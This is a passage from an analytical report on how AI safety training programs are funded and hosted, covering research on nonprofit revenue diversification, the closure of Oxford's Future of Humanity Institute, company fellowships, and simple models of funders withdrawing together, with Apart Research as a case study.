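D is 0 when all the money is of one type and 1 when the four types are equal. They then used a Cox model, which estimates how each characteristic changes the risk that an organisation will dissolve at a given time, if it has survived until then. After allowing for size, age, debt and other differences, the risk at D = 1 was about 40% lower than at D = 0. By the same estimate, a charity with two equal types of income, which has a D of 0.67, has a risk about 29% lower than a charity with only one type.

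This supports diversification, but it is only indirect evidence about having more funders. A charity funded only by grants from five foundations scores 0, the same as a charity funded only by one. Lu and colleagues also warned that their results show a correlation, and healthier charities may find it easier to attract different kinds of income. Some of the dissolved charities may have merged or finished their work. Projects that operate under a fiscal sponsor, such as Apart Research, would not normally appear separately in such data.

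The same study found a 6% lower risk among charities that earned most of their income from fees. This is modest support for selling services, although most entry programs earn far less than half their budget that way.

Other studies disagree about whether diversification helps. Lu and colleagues reviewed earlier work that linked it to survival in some samples, but in another only for certain arts organisations, while a study of community groups found no significant link. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Hung and Hager found mixed results and considered the arguments on each side about even. Diversification can give an organisation more flexibility, autonomy and local connections, but it also adds administrative costs and risks.

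Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues (2017) found in *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?* that organisations with four or more types of income were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one. But *Benefits and Drivers of Nonprofit Revenue Concentration*, a study of more than 200 Swiss charities, linked concentration to stronger growth. Both could be right, since focusing on one source may help an organisation grow while leaving it more financially vulnerable.

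The type of work matters too. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covered 11,335 emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed their finances. *The impact of revenue diversification on expected revenue* found that replacing earned income with donations made revenue steadier but lower, while replacing investment income with donations made it steadier and higher. The benefit may also shrink when organisations need it most. Choi (2025), in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, followed American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and found that diversification steadied their income less during the 2008 recession than in normal years.

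In practice, most nonprofits get most of their income from one type of source. *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025) examined 175 organisations in civil rights, the environment and youth services. In 74% of them, a single category, such as government or foundations, supplied at least half the revenue. The sample came from a current register, so it can't show whether organisations with other funding patterns had been more likely to close.

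Kelley and colleagues recommend concentrating on one or two categories and finding several funders within them. This suits entry programs better than general advice to diversify. An organiser who knows how to write to AI safety grantmakers can approach a third one with fairly little extra work, while setting up a paid service takes new skills and perhaps new staff. But none of these studies tested whether a charity funded by five foundations outlasts one funded by a single foundation.

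## The view that universities or AI companies should run the programs

Even a program with five funders has to persuade each of them again after a year or so. It could avoid much of this fundraising by joining an institution with a steadier income. The obvious candidates are universities, which already train researchers, and AI companies, which have money and computing power and hire people from the field.

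### What universities can offer

A university already employs professors, owns buildings and runs a payroll, so a new program inside it needs money only for what it adds. One example is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which faculty and students launched in May 2020 to work on reducing the risk of global catastrophes, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. It runs a summer research program for undergraduates, and two of its professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, teach a class on "preventing human extinction". If the class is part of their normal teaching, it can run again the next year without a grant application.

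Newcomers also risk less at a university. A student who tries AI safety research as part of a degree still has the degree if the research goes badly, while someone who leaves a job for a three-month fellowship may have little to show an employer outside the field. A university can also sponsor a foreign student's visa, which a small charity usually can't.

Finally, universities attract money that small charities find hard to reach, because public research agencies and wealthy donors outside the AI safety field are used to funding universities. In 2005, the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, according to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had a post in the philosophy faculty, asked the university's development office for some of it and used his share to start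 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. The first grant covered a few staff for three years, but the institute lasted nineteen years, compared with less than three for AI Safety Support.

### MATS and Stanford

MATS began as a collaboration with SERI, a Stanford initiative, when it was a two-month program in which students did alignment research under a mentor. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS and now runs it, had done independent research for SERI, and two of the early organisers had run SERI's hackathons and summer research programs. SERI therefore gave MATS experienced people and a name that presumably helped with recruitment.

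Open Philanthropy funded MATS through other organizations. It gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate charity, an early grant of $195,000 for the program and about $2 million for the third cohort. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records another $245,000 for that cohort's London extension, which went through Conjecture, an AI company. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1.2 million, probably in June 2023. If that date is right, the charity received the MATS grant just as its own services for newcomers were closing for lack of money.

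The fourth-cohort grants still described MATS as a collaboration with SERI. But Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, which records awards of $2.6 million, names AI Safety Support as the partner and doesn't mention Stanford. The formal link with Stanford therefore seems to have ended in the second half of 2023. After the November award, Open Philanthropy gave $3.4 million directly to MATS Research, the program's own organisation.

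None of these records includes a reason for the separation. MATS may have had little more to gain from a student and faculty initiative at another university, since it already had a budget in the millions and was bringing its fellows to Berkeley to meet researchers there. This is a guess, and the grant records would look the same if the reason had been a disagreement with Stanford.

The history of MATS is a poor test of university hosting. As far as the records show, Stanford never held the program's main grants, so MATS could leave without moving them. The university also had not brought SERI new funders. By June 2022, SERI had received over $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $125,000 from the SFF and $60,000 from EA Funds, which gives an effective number of funders of at most about 1.3. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest in this kind of work in 2022, both MATS and its university partner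 would have been in trouble.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI was much more integrated into its university. Oxford employed its staff and held its grants, and the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. Newcomers could enter through a summer program for undergraduates, scholarships for doctoral students, or the Research Scholars Programme, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led.

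According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty froze fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. For newcomers, this mattered more than the closure itself, because it stopped FHI from taking new research scholars more than three years before the institute closed. An institute can keep its existing researchers through a hiring freeze until their contracts end, but an entry program needs new people every year. The university later allowed some exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

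Funders wanted to give FHI more money. When Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, wanted to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project, a philanthropic funder offered to pay for it. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours, nearly the 30 hours assumed earlier for applying for a grant and reporting on it.

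FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy for the institute. FHI's staff told Ough that Oxford took this badly. An independent program with such a committed funder would have been fairly safe in those years, but at Oxford the faculty could stop FHI from using its funder's support.

The faculty had reasons to be irritated. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying for a guest's phone contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did FHI serious harm. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 and, in his resignation letter, criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university.

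Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, gave both sides some support in its final report. The Oxford Times reported that he described a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". But he also thought FHI may have needed to put more work into university politics and its relations with the faculty, according to The Decoder. Oxford's public statement gave no specific reason for the closure, though Bostrom said the university had told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

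The dispute became harder to resolve in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues while it investigated. FHI's staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the university would discuss this only with Bostrom, as its director. That August, the university cleared him of holding racist views. An independent charity would also have suffered from the scandal, but its board could have appointed someone to run it during the investigation.

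In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, found out in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him that the institute was closing and asked for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April. Its senior staff had considered moving to the physics faculty, joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university. The prestige of the Oxford name had helped FHI get started, and their reluctance to give it up made the institute slower to leave.

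Other groups fared better than FHI. The Centre for the Governance of AI left FHI to become a separate organisation. The Global Priorities Institute, whose research was closer to conventional academic philosophy, was still part of the same faculty when Ough wrote his article in November 2024. This suggests that Oxford's faculty could tolerate an unusual institute if its work looked familiar enough. An entry program that takes people without degrees, or judges its success by something other than papers, would be in a position closer to FHI's than to the Global Priorities Institute's.

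### Public money and the Berkeley internship

FHI relied on private donors, so its closure is weak evidence about public research money. The best recent test is the United States in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed large cuts to the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and NASA. Brendan Cantwell, who studies higher education, told Social Science Space that Congress rejected the cuts and kept university research funding roughly level. But the agencies had not yet released much of the money Congress had approved, and in 2025 they made fewer grants than in past years, though each tended to be a little larger.

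Larger grants are bad for small programs even if total spending hardly changes. An agency that makes its average grant 25% larger on the same budget has to make 20% fewer grants. An established laboratory may be able to include a training scheme in a large application, but a new camp would have to compete for a smaller number of awards.

Some universities lost money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. The American Association of University Professors examined institutions where the government froze or cancelled federal funding, starting with Columbia University. A well-run program at such a university could lose its grant or its host's help because of a dispute it had no part in. The organisers could do little about this, whereas FHI could have avoided some of its problems by filling in its travel forms.

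The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, continued to recruit interns in 2025, taking applications for its 2026 internship until 5 October. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, each intern works on a research project with a mentor, and most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. CHAI prefers interns to come to Berkeley but allows remote work.

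CHAI's internship resembles ordinary university life more than FHI did. Several of the mentors CHAI lists are doctoral students, and others are researchers with their own projects. They can take on an intern without CHAI hiring separate teaching staff, and mentor and intern both benefit if the project becomes a paper. This probably makes the internship cheap to run and easy for a university to accept.

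CHAI's internship is less useful as evidence about funding, because neither the advertisement nor the list of mentors identifies who pays. If a private donor pays for the interns, the program depends on that donor even though Berkeley provides the mentors and the setting. The internship's durability would then be evidence of a good relationship between the host and the funder, but little evidence of whether a university would pay if the funder left.

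### What AI companies can offer

An AI company can pay for a program from its own budget, and it employs many of the people newcomers most want to learn from. Independent programs already recruit mentors from AI companies, and an early round of MATS included some from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. A company that runs its own fellowship can give its researchers time to mentor as part of their jobs, and it can hire the fellows who do well.

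Direct hiring would have helped in the summer of 2023, when MATS graduates were waiting for LTFF grants to continue their research. A company can offer a fellow a job before the stipend ends, without a second funder having to assess them. Fellows who don't get an offer would still need a grant or another employer.

OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. It scheduled a pilot round from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI promised fellows a stipend, compute and a mentor, and expects each to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They can work remotely or in Berkeley. Applications closed on 3 May, and successful applicants were due to hear by 25 July, nearly twelve weeks later. That is longer than the eight weeks the LTFF promised in 2023, but OpenAI gave a firm date, which JJ Hepburn had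 wanted from funders.

Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* reports pay of $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month in compute credits, or roughly $80,000 in pay and $70,000 in compute per fellow over the whole fellowship. Per week, that is about three times the stipend and compute that MATS offered for the summer of 2026, though MATS also covered housing, meals and travel.

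Constellation, a nonprofit with a research centre in Berkeley, runs an independent program called the *Astra Fellowship*, which lasts five months, the same as OpenAI's fellowship. It pays $8,400 a month, with a research budget of about $15,000 a month. An OpenAI fellow gets about the same compute and roughly twice the pay. The higher stipend could decide whether someone can afford to leave a well-paid engineering job for a fellowship. It might also draw strong applicants away from independent programs.

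Anthropic's Fellows Program has separate tracks for safety and security. Constellation, its recruiting partner, handles the applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace. Applicants need permission to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic can't sponsor visas for fellows. This excludes many people who could join AI Safety Camp online or study at a foreign university.

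### OpenAI's Superalignment team and its grants

A company that fully funds safety work can also change or end it. The most prominent case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had earlier worked at FHI, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team of about 25 people within days. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of its compute it had promised.

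The team had also started a grant program for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes a $10 million fund, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

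At least some of this money remained available after the team dissolved. Six months later, Oxford's Department of Engineering Science publicised an award in *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), published that July, also acknowledged a Superalignment grant to one contributor. These researchers fared much better than people who lost promised grants when the FTX Future Fund collapsed, because OpenAI still had money after it reorganised its staff, while FTX was bankrupt.

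A program isn't durable just because its existing grants survive. A student with a one-year fellowship would need other funding when it ended, and the people at OpenAI who had designed the program, including Leike, were leaving. The Safety Fellowship is a new pilot with its own priorities, so students could not count on it to replace a second Superalignment grant.

The program was also very selective, with an acceptance rate below 2% according to the Oxford department, compared with 19% at the LTFF in the year after May 2023. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI made 50 awards averaging $200,000, that rate would mean more than 2,500 applicants. Most newcomers would still have needed another way into the field.

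OpenAI has continued to reorganise its safety work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the seven members of a team it had created in September 2024 to other jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that the company announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported on OpenAI's dissolved safety teams. OpenAI must have been planning the program before then, because a company can't arrange mentors and an outside workspace in a few hours, but the timing of the announcement made it look like a response to bad publicity.

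None of these teams was an entry program, and companies often move staff between teams without abandoning the work. Still, a fellowship needs managers who want it and researchers willing to mentor. The Superalignment team's end shows that a program could quickly lose both, even at a company that can easily pay for it.

### Company influence over research and careers

The main objection to company programs is that a company has an interest in what the research finds. It may prefer fellows who make its models easier to control over fellows who ask whether it should build them. Even if the company forbids nothing, a fellow who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid topics that would embarrass it.

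The OpenAI fellowship's priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, misuse and the oversight of AI agents, though OpenAI says other topics are possible. Remmelt Ellen's projects at AI Safety Camp, which aim to stop or slow AI development, would be hard to fit into this list, and a company probably wouldn't pay for many of them. Fellows also have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can't easily study how the company applies its own safety rules.

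OpenAI describes the fellowship as support for independent research, and it expects fellows to produce papers and other outputs that the wider field can use. Fellows have no access to its internal systems, which may make publishing easier because they see fewer company secrets. The company also puts research ability ahead of formal credentials and welcomes people from social science and cybersecurity, which could bring in critics as well as engineers. The fellows' independence will depend on whether they can publish results that OpenAI dislikes and still get a good reference or a job. The first round has barely begun, so there is no evidence on this yet.

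Defenders of company programs can also point out that every funder shapes research topics, as the LTFF did in 2023 when it favoured alignment. But unlike most charities, a company may sell the AI model that a paper describes as unsafe. The objection to company programs is therefore strongest for research on regulation or on a company's own failures. It is weaker for new methods of finding errors in AI systems, which both companies and their critics could use.

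Some people who start in programs outside AI companies later join those companies. Leike, for example, went from FHI to OpenAI and is now at Anthropic. A university or charity gives newcomers some time away from company priorities but can't decide where they work later. People who think safety researchers do the most good inside AI companies will count such careers as a success, while those who think the companies are the main source of danger may count them as a loss, whoever ran the fellowship.

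A company that funds research can reduce its influence over the work by letting someone else choose the projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, an international research fund, on the grounds that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the fund, which has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute's staff assessed more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and announced a first group of 60 grantees. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the money, so the fund could continue on a smaller scale if the company withdrew.

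Unlike a company fellowship, a grant from the Alignment Project does not by itself give a newcomer a mentor or a likely job offer at OpenAI. The grants suit people who already have a research plan and an institution to work in, and applicants came from 466 institutions. Someone in their first months in the field would usually need a program like MATS or AI Safety Camp first.

### The hosts compared

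| | Independent program | University program | Company program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | Its organisers, or a main funder by refusing to renew | The university or faculty, and any outside funder it relies on | The company's managers |
| Notice | Usually until existing money runs out, but a late decision can use up that time | At FHI, a sudden hiring freeze, then contracts that ended within months | OpenAI has committed to one round; it dissolved the Superalignment team within days |
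| What it pays for | From organisers' pay alone at AI Safety Camp to stipends, compute and housing at MATS | Salaries at FHI; at CHAI, mentoring on a research project | Stipend, compute, mentoring and workspace at OpenAI |
| Who gets in | Ranges from AI Safety Camp's broad intake to selective fellowships | FHI's scholars had to fit Oxford's hiring rules; CHAI takes interns in person or remotely | OpenAI favours research skill over credentials; Anthropic requires permission to work |
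| Open topics | Can include campaigns to stop AI, if a funder agrees | CHAI's mentors cover subjects from probability to social media and healthcare | OpenAI sets priorities, with room for other safety topics |

For participants, advance notice matters more than the institution's age. Oxford is centuries old, but that did not help a research scholar who could not join FHI in 2021. A student on a five-month company fellowship is safe if the company completes that round, even if it never runs another. Organisers and mentors have more to lose, because they may plan their careers around a program funded for only one year.

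Universities seem more open to varied research topics than FHI's closure might suggest. CHAI's mentors include people interested in brain science, cooperation between agents, and how recommendation systems affect conflict, several of which would seem remote to a funder focused on catastrophic risks from AI. University departments tend to restrict the form of the work by expecting papers and formal qualifications, while companies are more likely to restrict its conclusions.

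### Replacing a risk or adding one

Hosting by a university or AI company makes a program more secure mostly when the host pays for it, because the host can then replace an unreliable funder. If the host only employs the staff and receives an outside grant, the program needs both the host and the funder to agree to continue it every year.

Suppose that each year a funder has a one-in-five chance (f) of refusing to renew, a host has a one-in-twenty chance (h) of closing or blocking the program, and these events are independent of each other and from year to year. An independent program with one funder then has a (1 − f)⁵ chance of surviving five years. If it also needs a host's permission, the chance is ((1 − f)(1 − h))⁵, and if the host pays the whole cost, it is (1 − h)⁵. A host could also keep the program going for a year after a refusal, so that only two refusals in a row would close it.

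| Arrangement | Chance of surviving five years |
|---|---|
| One outside funder, no host | 33% |
| One outside funder, and a host that only holds the grant | 25% |
| One outside funder, and a host that covers one missed year | 67% |
| A host that pays for everything | 77% |

FHI had willing funders but an unwilling host, so it was in the second position. A university that covers salaries while a professor reapplies for a grant provides the third, and permanent staff and buildings help most here. Covering this gap provides most of the benefit of full funding at a much lower cost to the university.

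A company fellowship is in the last position, but its 77% chance of lasting five years holds only if the company rarely closes programs. If the company had a one-in-two chance of ending the fellowship each year, that figure would fall to 3%. A company's wealth affects how much it can offer fellows, but the yearly chance of closure, h, depends more on whether its managers stay interested.

Organisers can lower the risk from a host by keeping the program's money and legal identity elsewhere. MATS did this with Stanford, and it kept its main funder when the partnership ended. A program can also borrow mentors from several companies and rent rooms from a university without giving any of them the power to close it. But it gives up the chance that a host will pay its salaries in a bad year, so it should try to keep a larger reserve.

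Programs that look separate can depend on the same host. Besides its work for Anthropic and its own Astra Fellowship, Constellation offers desks to OpenAI's fellows and answers questions from OpenAI's applicants. If Constellation closed, the two companies could probably find other offices, and OpenAI's fellows can already work remotely. But for a few months, the closure could disrupt all three fellowships a newcomer might be choosing among.

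## Whether several funders fail at the same time

Funders can share a weakness, so a program with four funders is safer than one with a single funder only if the four are unlikely to all stop funding it in the same year.

### Independent funders and a common shock

In a simple model with invented figures, each funder has a 20% chance each year of not renewing its grant, so a program with one funder has a 20% chance each year of losing all its money.

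Now suppose four funders each give a quarter of the budget and decide independently, each with a 20% chance of refusing to renew. The program loses everything only if all four refuse, and the chance of that is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Smaller losses become more common, however. The chance that all four renew is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the organisers have to replace at least one grant in 59% of years. The chance of losing exactly one is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, also about 41%, which leaves an 18% chance of losing half the budget or more.

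A common shock is one event that makes several funders cut or refuse grants at the same time. Suppose one happens in 10% of years and makes all four withdraw. For a fair comparison, each funder's total risk should stay at 20%. The shock accounts for 10 percentage points of that. In the other 90% of years, each funder drops out independently with probability q, where

0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2

This makes q one in nine. With n funders, the chance of losing everything is

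0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n rises, but the first does not change. The chance of total loss is 20% with one funder, 11.1% with two and 10.01% with four, and adding more funders cannot bring it below 10%.

| | Lose at least one funder | Lose half the budget or more | Lose everything | Avoid total loss for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
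| Four independent funders | 59% | 18% | 0.16% | 99% |
| Four funders with a common shock | 44% | 16% | 10% | 59% |

The effective number of funders is 4 in both of the last two rows because it measures only how evenly the money is divided. To get the chance of total loss below 10%, the program needs a funder that the shock doesn't affect. If one of the four were such a funder, with the same 20% risk, that chance would fall to about 2%. In a bad year, though, the program might have only a quarter of its budget.

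Real shocks are usually milder than this. After FTX collapsed, the LTFF ran short of money and raised its bar for grants, but Open Philanthropy still gave MATS $3.4 million in 2023. Suppose each funder's chance of refusing rose to 60% in a shock, instead of 100%, while its overall chance of refusing stayed at 20%. A program with four funders would then have a 1.3% chance of losing all its funding, and one with eight would have a 0.2% chance. Adding funders of the same kind therefore helps if a bad year makes them more selective, but not if it stops them all from giving.

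### Apart Research's appeal

Apart Research's experience in 2025 is the best test of diversification among entry programs. Apart described its funding pool as one of the more diverse among organisations in its position, and in its Manifund appeal it cited that diversity, including partnerships and sponsorships, as its protection against running out of money. Yet it was asking for $954,800 and had about three weeks to raise it.

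An early copy of Apart Research's appeal lists three sources for the $680,000 it had raised in the previous twelve months: the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. The LTFF, the Foresight Institute and ACX, a grants program run by the blogger Scott Alexander, had given money earlier. If Apart received all of the $294,000 that the SFF recommended for it in 2024 within those twelve months, the SFF provided 43% of the total. In that case, the effective number of funders was between 2.0 and 2.9, depending on how the other two split the rest.

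Apart's immediate problem was that the LTFF turned down its application. Apart had done better than expected with its previous LTFF grant and was confident of another. By Apart's account, its application was the second-highest rated of those its assessing manager handled, but the LTFF was short of money and could not afford a grant of that size. Late replies from funders then left Apart little time to look elsewhere.

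Open Philanthropy had supported Apart from early on and had not withdrawn. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)* records two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. Open Philanthropy's later grants were also fairly small, and Apart thought an organisation of its size needed larger ones. Apart found the funder's reluctance hard to understand, suspected that the reviews had not been very thorough, and regretted having no chance to answer the reviewers' doubts.

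Apart did not lose every funder at once. The LTFF couldn't pay, and Open Philanthropy did not increase its support enough to fill the gap. Apart had also planned to grow, with a proposed budget 40% larger than what it had raised the previous year. A growing organisation needs most of its funders to renew and at least one to give more, so even one refusal can cause a crisis. In the model with four independent funders, at least one refuses in 59% of years.

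Apart published a list of what it could have done better, including watching for shortfalls at the foundations it depended on and relying less on its past results to predict their next decisions. It had based its growth on the rise in its income from 2022 to 2024, and had expected funding to increase as AI advanced. It wished it had spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London, because it usually heard their doubts only after they had decided. It had also told too few people about its work, and its applications had left out the personal stories that turned out to matter to funders.

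Most of these changes would have improved Apart's chances with the funders it already had. Only one, finding donors outside AI safety, would have made it less dependent on them as a group. Apart estimated that this usually takes two years and was certain it would be possible by 2026. Its money was due to run out in June 2025, so by the time it launched the appeal, it was too late to start looking for those donors.

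Early in Apart Research's public appeal on Manifund, ten people had offered a total of $346, and the platform would not release any money until offers reached $10,000. Apart survived, but by November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number in its summer budget, so it presumably raised much less than the full $954,800.

Apart Research also changed its leadership. It said in a comment on Manifund that its co-founder, Esben Kran, had become chairman and was serving as interim chief executive while the board looked for a replacement. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister company. In 2025 the SFF recommended $53,000 for Seldon Labs, which appears to be the same company. Apart is not on the SFF's published list for that year, but the list leaves out some recommendations, and Apart may not have applied.

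Apart's hackathons kept growing. A November 2025 hackathon with BlueDot Impact, which offers AI safety courses, drew more than 1,000 participants. When Kamil, who runs operations at Apart, announced another for April 2026, he said the hackathons had drawn more than 7,000 participants across over 55 events. The longer programs did not keep up, and in November Apart was turning away qualified applicants and wanted about $90,000 to hire another research project manager.

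Apart met its own standard of continuing into 2026. Having several supporters may have helped it survive at half the planned size, which is roughly what diversification should achieve. But Apart still had to do without some staff and could not take some applicants.

### Restricted money as a limit on diversification

Apart could usually raise money for specific research projects, and named OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foresight Institute, Schmidt Sciences and sympathetic companies among the available sources. It struggled to raise general support for field-building, the work of finding and training newcomers, and depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the SFF for it. There were a few new opportunities, but they favoured people who knew particular wealthy donors. Apart, whose team was spread around the world, thought it missed some of these because it had too few people in the San Francisco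 Bay Area.

Two other funders fit this pattern, and a hackathon for people who have not yet chosen a research question would struggle to qualify for grants from either. The AI Safety Fund gave 11 grantees more than $5 million, or over $450,000 each on average, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, but it had asked for proposals on set subjects, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Canadian research organisation chose four projects to receive up to $165,000 a year each.

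The effective number of funders can hide this problem. Suppose an organization has a $1 million budget. Three funders each give $200,000 for research, and a fourth gives $400,000 in general support, which pays for the entire entry program. The effective number of funders is 3.6 for the whole budget but only 1 for the entry program. If the fourth funder left, the other three would still pay for research, but the entry program would close. Research grants often include money for overheads, but at 10% of each grant, this would cover only $60,000 of the missing $400,000.

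An organisation can sometimes avoid this problem by making its training part of its research, as FAR.AI plans to do. Apart's project managers help fellows produce papers, so a research funder might reasonably pay part of a manager's salary. But hackathons and introductory courses reach people before they have a project, and most of those people will never produce a paper.

Adapting to a funder can also change who gets into a program. In its 2025 appeal, Apart called remote, part-time work essential for helping mid-career people move into AI safety. Its 2026 entry on the Foresight Institute's website, *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, describes a full-time, in-person fellowship of six to eight weeks on projects relevant to security. Apart may have wanted this format anyway, and full-time fellows can get more done. But the format will be harder for people with jobs and families, whom Apart had made a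 particular effort to reach.

### What makes funders fail together

The simplest reason for several funders to fail at the same time is that they share a donor. Open Philanthropy, for example, supplied about 40% of the LTFF's funding. Sometimes grants listed under two funders are the same money. In the round that included Lightspeed Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or a related company had already paid some of the sums that Lightspeed recommended, as speculation grants. A program that listed both as separate income would have counted that money twice.

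Smaller groups can also depend on funders indirectly. The organisers of a hackathon hub in Bogotá worked unpaid, received about $3,030 from Apart and spent about $400 from their own budget. If Apart had closed, they would have lost 88% of their cash, even though they might never have applied to any of Apart's funders.

Funders can also share evaluators, as AI Safety Camp's organisers said the SFF and the LTFF did. Evaluators in the SFF's process discuss applications together and then adjust their estimates. These discussions may correct mistakes, but one persuasive evaluator who is wrong may lead several others to lower their scores.

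Funders with separate money and staff are still linked if they defer to each other's decisions. AI Safety Support's hesitant donor, for example, waited for the LTFF to decide first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what its evaluators would probably have supported with another $5 million or $15 million. For MATS, the figures are $90,000 and $220,000. Such a list could help other donors find good projects, but it could also make their choices more alike.

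Following this list is a reasonable choice for a donor with no time to assess programs. It includes some organisations missing from the main announcement, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which would have received $360,000 of the first $5 million. But if those twelve evaluators misjudged a program, every donor who followed them would probably repeat the mistake.

The last of these links is a common source of wealth. Moskovitz, Tallinn and many of the LTFF's individual donors all had money tied to technology or cryptocurrency. Two donors who have never met may both cut their giving after the same fall in the market. Government money, such as the money behind the Canadian grants, depends less on share prices and more on elections and budgets, so adding it should spread the risk better than adding another technology founder's donations.

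Funders with unrelated sources of money can still affect each other, because people who lose one grant apply for others. Apart pointed out that cuts to American science funding, including $3 billion in cancelled funding for Harvard, had increased the number of groups seeking private money. FTX's collapse likewise increased the number of applicants to the LTFF. A private foundation whose budget has not changed may become more selective because a public agency cut its spending.

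### How matching grants link donors

Matching grants also tie one funder's money to other donors' money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges in 2025 to spread funding more widely and make organisations more independent. It recommended $9.7 million in matching pledges, 28% of the round's total. If a program with a pledge fails to raise donations, it loses the match as well.

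The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety nonprofit, came close to raising much less than it did. The SFF had agreed to match donations one-to-one, up to about $1.6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then until the end of the campaign. This secured the whole match and brought the total to about $3.4 million. If giving had stopped on Christmas Eve, MIRI would have received only about $1.03 million including the match, compared with $2.1 million if the SFF's $1.6 million had been an unconditional grant.

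The campaign also shows that a match can attract new donors. MIRI estimated that about 350 people gave, 195 of them for the first time. If many of these new donors give again without a match, MIRI will have a new source of income that no single grantmaker controls. The 155 returning donors provided 62% of the money raised, so keeping a donor can be worth more than finding a new one. Few entry programs are as well known as MIRI, but even a camp with fifty regular donors would have some money that didn't depend on a funding round.

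### Evidence that funders disagree

The SFF's 2025 panels also disagreed about organizations other than AI Safety Camp and MATS. The main panel recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, which runs a research fellowship for people from other fields, while the Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000. For MIRI, the main panel recommended $46,000 and the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000. The MIRI figures are less useful for comparing the panels, because two of the main panel's six members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and may have had to recuse themselves.

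The fund's published list has 88 entries. The main panel and the Freedom Track both recommended money for 46 of them, only one did for 39, and neither did for three. That is a lot of disagreement for panels that shared one application process, and it suggests that a second independent panel is worth having even if the money comes from the same person.

But the list exaggerates the disagreement, because it leaves out applications that everyone rejected. If both panels had also rejected a hypothetical 100 other projects, they would have agreed on 149 of 188 applications (79%) instead of 49 of 88 (56%). Panels can also differ because they have different aims or budgets, and one panel may give less to a project it likes if it expects the other to pay.

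In the discussion of Apart's appeal, people argued about whether funders copy each other. One participant asked whether Apart was in the same position as the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that appeared to have run out of money. The participant believed, but said they had not confirmed, that a major funder, by which they meant Open Philanthropy, had withdrawn and caused other funders to pull out too.

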